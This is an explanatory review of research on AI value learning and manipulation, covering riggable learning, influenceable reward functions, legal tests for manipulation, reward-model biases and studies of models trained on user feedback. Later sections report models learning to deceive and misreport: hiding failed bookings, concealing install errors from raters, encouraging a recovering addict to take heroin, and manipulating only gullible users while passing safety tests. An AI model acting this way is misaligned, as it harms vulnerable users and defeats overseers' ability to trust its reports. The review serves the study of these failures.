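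Shah described an AI with two parts. An estimator infers rewards from people's behaviour with the noisy-rational rule, and an actor with an accurate model of the world tries to get the highest score from the estimator. He agreed that the actor would manipulate the estimator by giving people heroin, which would make the estimator infer that they loved it. The actor can do this because it has information about heroin that the estimator lacks. This system is the AI with two conflicting models that Taylor had described.

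Shah argued that CIRL has a single agent whose policy is optimal for a game with a fixed but unknown reward. Such a policy must be consistent with Bayesian updating about that reward, so the agent can't rig its own learning. It may still do harm in the real world, where people don't behave as the game assumes. In his example, the agent might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, conclude that they love it, and then give them large amounts of it, but it would not give them heroin in order to reach that conclusion.

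Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the two parts, the estimator and the actor, needn't conflict. Suppose both learn that a person would refuse heroin if asked first, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. Both then need a reward function that explains these facts. One candidate gives reward for refusing heroin when asked first and for having it when it is forced. If this candidate becomes plausible enough, both will agree that forcing heroin on the person is the best policy, and neither will have tricked the other.

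He added that updating by Bayes' rule could make the problem worse. Someone might design an AI to ignore what people do after it has forced something on them. But a Bayesian AI that assumes people are rational has to explain that behaviour as soon as it can predict it, even if it never observes the behaviour.

Designers also could not exclude conditional rewards as unnatural, because people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. A single ordinary reward function for eating behaves exactly like one that switches between two goals, so saying that the reward is fixed rules out very little.

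Armstrong granted that CIRL is slightly safer than ordinary IRL, because the human can say "don't give me heroin" and the AI may have asked her before it considers forcing it on her. He expected this advantage to disappear with very capable AI, which could predict all the circumstances in which she would or wouldn't say this. It might also find some similar influence that nobody had thought to ask it about.

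Shah clarified that he was claiming only that an optimal policy for a CIRL game will not rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, not that writing down such a game makes an AI safe. He agreed that assuming rationality while considering every possible reward function would be very strange and probably unsafe. Armstrong accepted that he had misunderstood Shah, but still warned that some processes only look like a prior with updates. For example, if an AI starts at even odds between cake and death and then updates on whatever its programmer says, its learning process is entirely riggable if it can influence what the programmer says.

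### When the fixed reward favours influence

Even an AI with the right values and no incentive to rig its learning may still have a reason to influence people. In Armstrong's example, an AI has correctly determined that an operation would help a patient, but it may operate only with the patient's consent. A reward for operating with consent can reasonably describe what the patient values, but it also gives the AI a reason to get the patient to agree. Someone else must define what counts as genuine consent.

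According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an agent will seek to manipulate a person's action if it gains more from doing so than from observing what the person would have done. An AI that treats people's values as fixed, and whose theory of their behaviour recognises its own influence, loses evidence about those values when it overrides people. This gives it one reason to hold back while it is unsure what they want, but the reason weakens as it becomes more certain.

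A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described the extreme case, an AI whose reward function is certain from the start and measures how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can alter that reward function, so its learning is unriggable, but it still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Treating values as fixed removes an AI's reason to influence people in order to change what it learns, but the AI still needs the theory of expression to recognize that a drugged smile is not what the teacher wanted.

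## Which influences count as manipulation

A theory of expression that disregards a drugged smile still has to accept others as genuine, such as the smile of someone who has just received a present. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty by changing two details of his heroin model. The AI gives a man a sock instead of forcing heroin on him, and the man then looks for a second sock instead of craving more heroin. The model's formal structure is unchanged, but hardly anyone would object to the gift.

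The corrected theory rightly ignores a man's search for heroin, but it would also ignore a search for a second sock by a man who has only one and so has a good reason to want another. The AI can't tell from his behaviour which theory to apply, because he behaves the same way in both cases.

Whoever writes the theory therefore needs a standard for which changes in a person are legitimate. Three cases help to compare the possible standards:

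- **Heroin:** The AI forces heroin on the man, as in Armstrong's model.
- **Opera:** An AI tutor gives opera lessons to a woman who was indifferent to opera, and she comes to love it.
- **Feed:** A recommendation system shows a man posts that make him angry, because he reads those to the end. A year later he is an angrier person and looks for such posts himself.

| An influence is acceptable if... | Heroin | Opera | Feed |
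|---|---|---|---|
| the person's earlier values favour it | No | Only if she had some reason to want it | Probably not |
| the person's later values favour it | Yes, while he craves heroin | Yes | Yes, while he stays angry |
| the person wants to change in this way | No | Yes, if she wished she liked opera | Only if he wanted to be angrier |
| the person would endorse it if fully informed | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
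| it is not covert | Yes | Yes | Not if he fails to notice it |
| the AI does not intend to change the person | No | No | Depends on the system |

Most people would presumably reject the heroin and accept the opera lessons. Judging by the person's later values would wrongly allow the heroin, and so would asking only whether the influence is covert. Asking only about intent would wrongly count the lessons as manipulation, since a tutor means to change her students.

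### Judging by earlier or later values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model in which the AI's actions can change what a person values. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. After the AI takes an action a, both can change, with probability

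T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently in different cognitive states. The AI influences the person if their cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self.

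| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. To choose a policy, someone has to decide which version of Bob judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide this. The totals below come from applying them to three steps, starting from ordinary Bob.

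| Objective | Who judges each step | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if the AI always influences Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the AI may not alter his development | 30 | Forbidden |
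| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | 10 (one step) | −100 (one step) |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designers choose | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, each of whom can veto anything worse than inaction | Allowed | Forbidden |

Real-time and final reward both favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under real-time reward, his initial objection subtracts 100 points, but his later enthusiasm adds more than that. Under final reward, the objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, and that the standard way to train language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it.

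Planning fewer steps ahead sometimes removes the AI's incentive to influence people. Over two steps, real-time reward gives 20 for leaving Bob alone and 0 for influencing him, so the AI leaves him alone. But a short horizon can leave out harm that influence causes later. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait pleases users at once and then makes them distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait and one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it.

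Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, which seems safer. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the AI will work to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Initial reward can also lead the AI to change someone. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates each step at −10. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward lead to the same result.

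The constrained objective prevents this by forbidding any change that would not have happened without the AI. It also rules out the opera lessons, along with most teaching and therapy.

### A veto for every possible self

With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to allow some influence without deciding which kinds are legitimate. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI picks one whose score can't be raised under any of the reward functions without lowering it under another.

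This rule seems to suit the three cases. The man who avoids heroin vetoes the injection, and a man who dislikes being angry vetoes the feed. If the opera student is indifferent to the lessons at first and loves them later, neither version of her vetoes them. But the rule gives a veto to every cognitive state that the AI could bring about. If the AI could also make her hate opera, the version of her who hates it can veto the lessons, even if the AI never intends to create that version. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as the AI gains more ways to change people.

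Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, which Carroll and colleagues consider its main weakness. But it can also permit doubtful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD favours this because both the original and the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Yet Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5 when he becomes anxious. ParetoUD compares the outcomes using each version's preferences, and doesn't account for the harm of making Charlie harder to satisfy.

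### The same numbers with the opposite answer

Carroll and colleagues also give a formal equivalent of the sock example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while tired but is glad of once she has more energy. Her scores and the way she changes are identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only this information must treat them alike, either nudging Diana and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist or leaving both alone.

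Anyone who thinks that Diana should get the nudge and Bob should be left alone needs a reason from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that the nudge is right, since Diana may legitimately prefer not to be bothered. They also consider the objection that the model is missing information that would distinguish the two cases. They accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. Even so, if information is missing, a sensible next step is to ask Diana and Bob how they want to change.

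### Asking people how they want to change

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommendation system needs information about people's meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from manipulative ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that led him to like them would change his preferences in a direction he already wanted.

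People also care about how a change happens. The opera student might be happy for lessons to change her taste but object to a drug that had the same effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content.

This standard can distinguish the sock case from the heroin case, because the man presumably doesn't mind becoming someone who wants a second sock but does mind becoming an addict. It can also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if she wants to be a person who exercises and he doesn't want to be a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent these preferences, because its reward functions score events and not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest adding scores for those changes.

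*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The other 82% would not necessarily accept such influence, since they may have objected to it without mentioning it. Respondents also sometimes made exceptions for behaviour that a user requests, as the opera student does with her lessons. This suggests that a ban on all influence would not suit everyone.

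Ashton and Franklin admit that an AI could first change a person's meta-preferences and then their ordinary preferences, with the person's full approval. They consider meta-preferences more stable, because a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability gives some protection against a passing temptation, but less against a feed that someone reads every day for years. After a year of angry posts, that person may think that anyone who isn't angry hasn't been paying attention.

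Kanwal and Tran build meta-preferences into their proposal as limits on how an AI may change people. One limit caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI may have shaped the preferences used in that judgement. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation, but applying that one requires a standard for recognising manipulation.

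Asking people before the influence begins avoids part of this problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account in its recommendations. It could later ask them whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that a platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and that respecting some meta-preferences would be unethical.

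### What a better-informed person would endorse

Another possible standard is what the person would approve of if they understood everything relevant. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think this works for some changes in preference. If a woman stops wanting a medicine because she learns that it doesn't work, an AI should follow her better-informed preference.

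They argue that it fails when someone's values change without the person becoming better informed. Values can drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or change because the person decides to change them. One of their examples is practising an art form to appreciate it better, which is close to the opera case. To find out what loving opera is like, the student may have to listen to so much of it that she starts to love it. Her values would then already have changed by the time she was fully informed and could give the opinion we wanted.

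It is also hard to find out what a fully informed person would say. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, and thought that such an observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can be made omniscient and then asked, and that correcting people's actual answers for every bias runs into Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. We may be confident enough of the answer about heroin without asking, but a well-informed man might be angry about some of the news in the feed and calm about the rest, and people with different politics would disagree about which news would anger him.

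### Covertness, intent and harm

The remaining standards concern the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four features used in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find problems with each feature and do not settle on one definition.

An influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Covertness matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective.

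By this definition, forcing heroin on a man openly is not manipulation. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help an AI that learns values, because the man's craving is bad evidence of his values whether or not he knew about the injection. Ashton and Franklin reject the requirement that manipulation be covert, and argue that we can be manipulated even when we know about the influence and how it works. For example, the man with the angry feed might read an article explaining how the feed affects him and still keep getting angrier. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires, which seems about right.

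Covertness is also hard to measure. Few people understand how a recommendation system chooses posts, so nearly everything it does is covert by a strict test. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that an AI has a mind. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. One test they cite, by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. The opera tutor can meet all four conditions, so intent alone does not make an influence manipulative.

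A system's lack of intent does not make the behaviour it produces better evidence of what a person values. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that some angry content spreads because recommendation systems learn that it gets attention, though they add that users and publishers probably contribute. Such a system may never plan to make anyone angrier, but if it does so by accident, it has still partly caused that person's new habits. Intent is more useful for predicting what a system will do next, since a system that plans to influence people will look for another way when someone blocks the first.

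If the definition of manipulation includes harm, it needs a baseline for comparison. One approach is to check whether the person would have been better off without the AI's action. For a feed, "without the AI's action" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and the user might be calmer under some of these and angrier under others. Someone then has to decide whether the difference is a harm. Carroll and colleagues also describe cases that people classify differently, such as making organ donation the default, which increases registrations by relying on inertia. People can also manipulate with true statements, as when someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes.

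### Some human values, but not all of them

One researcher suggested to Armstrong that manipulation is hard to separate from explanation, or even from asking people about their preferences. False explanations are easier to deal with, because an AI could test whether the person can now predict what will happen. An AI that draws attention to only one of a person's conflicting motives is harder to deal with. Everything it says may be true, and the person may understand it perfectly, but the AI has still affected which motive the person acts on.

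Armstrong agreed. He thought that manipulation can't be defined without any reference to human values, but that a definition does not need all of them. A definition that needed all of them would be useless for value learning, because the AI would have to finish learning people's values before it could tell which evidence to trust. A partial list of values might rule out causing addiction and exploiting false beliefs while leaving open whether anyone should like opera. But it would not settle the case of the two motives, where the person is neither deceived nor addicted.

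Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer one source for the values on the list. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, rather than simply try to satisfy someone's preferences. A general assistant, for instance, would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these norms. They still see a place for learning preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh price against quality.

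People's expectations of a role can distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, even when a formal model treats the two the same. People expect a tutor to change a student's taste and a personal trainer to nudge a tired client, but they don't expect either to do so by giving someone heroin. These expectations don't depend on knowing what the student or client will eventually value, so an AI could apply them while it is still learning people's values.

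The proposal gives less guidance when the norms of a role are in dispute. A feed could have the role of a newspaper, an entertainer or an advertiser, and the acceptable amount of anger would differ for each. Negotiation may produce a rule, but the company that runs the feed will probably have more say than its readers. Everyone could also agree on a bad norm. The approach therefore replaces a question about one person's true values with a political question, though societies at least have procedures for answering political questions.

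### The test in European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains one result of such a procedure. As reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Several conditions must all hold, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, explains:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
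- It leads them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The test combines several of the standards above. It depends on the technique, the person's ability to decide and the harm, but not on whether the person's earlier or later self approves.

The role of intent is less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets "purposefully" in terms of intent, to distinguish systematic manipulation from chance. But the Act's ban covers effects as well as aims, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that it applies even without intent to manipulate. The two readings may be compatible if "purposefully" describes how the technique works rather than what the company wanted.

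The opera lessons should pass easily. They may well lead the student to buy tickets she would not otherwise have bought, but they don't impair her ability to make an informed decision or cause her significant harm. Forcing heroin on someone does both, yet it is doubtful whether an open injection is a manipulative or deceptive technique, so a prosecutor would do better to use other laws. The feed is the hardest case. Anger is not a decision, so a court would have to find a decision that the anger caused and a significant harm that followed from that decision. It would also have to decide whether the anger had impaired the man's judgement or whether he had learned about things that warranted anger.

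The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, describes the danger as techniques that subvert people's autonomy, decision-making and free choices. A court can interpret those words case by case, after hearing from the people involved. An AI applying them to its own conduct would have to predict what each person would have decided without its influence, and whether that influence had impaired their judgement.

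## What systems learn when feedback is taken at face value

The usual methods of training language models on people's ratings do not account for whether an answer impaired the rater's judgement. If paid raters tend to choose flattering answers, a reward model fitted to their comparisons by the Bradley–Terry rule can fit this tendency only by giving those answers a higher reward. Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Training can then skip estimating values and directly make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

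Both methods in effect build in a no-bias theory, but the comparison with the heroin model is loose. The AI in that model reasons from an explicit theory of how the man's values produce his behaviour, whereas a language model trained on ratings need not contain any theory of its users. Even if it can explain how flattery distorts judgement, the training only encourages it to use that knowledge to get better ratings. In this respect it is more like the AI whose fixed reward measured how much its teacher smiled.

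### Reward models that exaggerate raters' tastes

Even if raters' choices reflected their values, a reward model could still infer the wrong preferences from them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user).

The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

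Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Commercial language models acting as judges had similar problems. They chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

One possible cause is in the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have liked something that often comes with jargon, such as knowledge of the subject. A reward model that only has to predict their choices can use jargon as a shortcut. In the test pairs, which separated the features from the content, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices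 and +0.36 with the reward model's.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer without it. Average disagreement with the majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

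For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the correction widened that gap. Whether this made the models worse depends on whether people's preference for such answers is an error. The test cannot settle that, because it uses the majority vote as its standard.

### Training on users who can be won over

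The people in those tests judged finished answers, and nothing they said affected what they read next. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) uses simulated users in four settings to study what happens when a model repeatedly talks to users, collects their ratings and learns from them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
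|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
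| Politics | Asks about a political issue | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose earlier safety training made it behave well at the start, apart from some bad advice in the third setting. Other copies of it played most of the users and gave most of the ratings. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations and trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, not comparisons between conversations.

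Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay clean after an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit. The model told him that heroin did help his creativity and that a small hit was a great idea. In another, it suggested that a transplant patient take a break from the drug that stops his body from rejecting the organ.

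The chef already has the craving, so nobody has to inject him to get a good rating. He sincerely likes an answer that supports the craving, and training that takes his rating at face value treats that answer as good advice.

### Harming only the users who reward it

Many people would presumably give a bad rating to an answer that encouraged them to take heroin, so in a further experiment on therapy talk, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users reward harmful answers. The model could see notes on each user's history, which hinted at which users these were. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

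They illustrated this with two versions of a chef called Mateo, who asks for help with his anger after shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. The notes describe one version as independent, and the model praises his honesty and offers to explore the causes of his anger. The notes describe the other as gullible. The model tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

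Under a no-bias theory, this looks like good personalisation. Mateo is gullible and rates such answers highly, so giving them to him looks the same as giving vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs a theory in which some users' ratings are worse evidence of their values than others'.

The notes probably made these users easier to find than they would be in real life. In follow-up tests, half of the users rewarded harmful answers and the clues were weaker. The model could still learn to identify those users, though it had slightly more trouble in some tests. It relied on small differences in their first messages or, when those contained no clue, on their reaction to its first reply.

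### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users reward harmful answers | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users do | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
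| Therapy talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

By these scores, the model that targeted 2% of users looks no worse than the original, because the tests use general questions and this model behaves badly only when something suggests that the user will reward it for doing so. More worryingly, mixing standard safety examples into the training data made the model score better than it had before training (last row), but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

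The other safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful, whatever the user's rating. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

The filter amounts to a rough intermediate theory, because it sets aside ratings of certain kinds of answer and trusts the rest. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. In booking and action advice, the filter often failed to detect the problem.

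One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model trained without a filter invented dates and a price. The model trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or trailer before buying a pass. This reply hid the failed booking just as well and was harder to catch. The training favoured behaviour that the list of errors left out, as it would in Armstrong's example if the designers forgot to list cocaine.

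Williams and colleagues also gave models a hidden scratchpad for their reasoning. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it was distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. If this happens generally, training on feedback taken at face value may teach a model to treat a user's approval as proof that its answer was good, which would make the comparison with a theory that assumes no bias closer.

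### What simulated users can establish

The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiments cannot measure how many real people would. They show what this training does if such people exist and the model can recognise them. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback is not representative in every setting, but find it plausible for some minority of users. The 2% result makes this a fairly modest assumption. The booking assumption is even weaker, since nearly anyone might thank an assistant for a reservation they believe exists.

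They did not test real users because it would have been expensive and, with subjects like these, possibly unethical. They point to a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks. After training on human feedback, models misled people with limited time or skill into overrating answers to questions and programming problems.

The people in that study stood in for paid raters, who are harder to target than users. A model usually knows nothing about its rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a chatbot that remembers its user can learn what works on that person. Developers still have reasons to use ratings from users, which cost nothing and may help to keep customers. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some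 of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but they are too few to show that the training was responsible.

Their experiments may also understate the problem. They trained mostly on conversations of one or two turns, because longer ones made training unstable. With a better training method, a model might learn slower and more effective ways to influence people.

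### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Even a user who isn't gullible can be misled in the booking example, because they can't see that the booking failed. Real raters have made this kind of mistake. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well.

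Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training learns from such raters. They keep the noisy-rational rule but apply it to what the rater believes. After seeing evidence o, such as a log file, the rater gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o). The rater's estimate of how well things went is

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of what happened, and the sum runs over every course of events that the rater considers possible. A system that assumes raters see everything will learn V and treat it as G.

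In the main example, an AI has installed a driver for a graphics card, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a program worth another 10. The attempt succeeds half the time, and a failure subtracts 5 points. The AI can log any errors or run a command that hides them. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point, because the rater dislikes it.

If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the AI never tried, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. The rater therefore estimates the total as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An openly logged failure has a total of −4, so a hidden failure looks better to the rater than a logged one.

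| What the AI does after installing the driver | True expected value | Expected value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the AI to hide errors, even though the rater has sensible values, states them honestly and is rather suspicious. With these numbers, the AI would stop hiding errors only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

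Greater suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the AI ought to stop, but the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping leaves the log silent, so it looks bad to the rater. The AI instead learns to attempt the installation with full logging, only to prove that it isn't hiding anything. The true value of this choice is −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that, if what happened fully determines the log, any worse policy that training prefers to the best one must involve at least one of these problems.

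### What a correct model of beliefs restores

If the system knows what raters believe after seeing each log, it can treat a good rating as approval of what the rater thought had happened. This intermediate theory accounts for one kind of rater error, false beliefs about events.

Lang and colleagues tested this on four small installation problems with a simulated rater. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account chose the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

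The remaining failure was the problem shown in the table above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI used the command that hides errors, so ratings determine only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers both equally likely, true values of 11 and 11 lead to the same ratings as 21 for a success with the command and 1 for a success without it. Under the second pair, trying CUDA is worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 with errors hidden and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 with errors logged. A system that happened to learn the second pair would hide errors even though it modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

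They show that, in general, ratings determine the true values except for a constant, which is harmless, and any change to the values that cancels out under the rater's beliefs. They call these possible changes the ambiguity. Some problems have no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes about values. In others, the ambiguity is so large that a system with a correct model of the rater's beliefs could do worse than one that took the ratings at face value.

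### Features in place of whole histories

Lang and Forré suggest that people judge a long task by its features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw, rather than by imagining every possible course of events and giving each one a probability. In their model, a rating is the sum of the features that the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it.

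In one example, a rater looks at several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a system could infer that they are desirable. The problem disappears if the system has information about what the rater missed and the rater spots the flaw in one more program.

A system that takes ratings at face value underestimates harms more the harder they are to notice. Suppose working code is worth 5 points and a security flaw takes away 20. The rater gives 5 to a program whose flaw they miss and −15 to an otherwise identical program whose flaw is obvious. A system with a record of which flaw the rater noticed can subtract one rating from the other and recover the full 20. A system that takes both ratings at face value treats them as ratings of two equally flawed programs, averages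 them to −5, and estimates that the flaw takes away 10. If raters missed nine flaws in ten, the estimate would be only 2.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the features of everything the AI might do can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that raters believe they see. Raters can misjudge particular cases, as long as the system's model of the raters accounts for these mistakes and the raters recognise each important feature in at least one case.

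It is hard to know exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if no ambiguity remains. But a more flexible model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and can leave more. Over-biased theories have a more severe version of this problem. Lang and Forré propose building a flexible model from the internal workings of large language models, which may already represent many of the concepts that people use, but they have not tested the idea.

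A model of the user's beliefs would help with some of the harms that Williams and colleagues found. In the booking setting, a system that modelled the user's belief that her reservation was real could learn from her thumbs-up that she approves of real reservations, and stop inventing fake ones. The transplant patient's case is harder. He knows what the chatbot told him and what he did, and may be wrong only about what a missed dose will do to him later, so the model would also have to cover his beliefs about the future. The chef may have no false belief to correct. He remembers the overdose and the promise to his wife, and he could still give a thumbs-up when the chatbot tells him to take the heroin.
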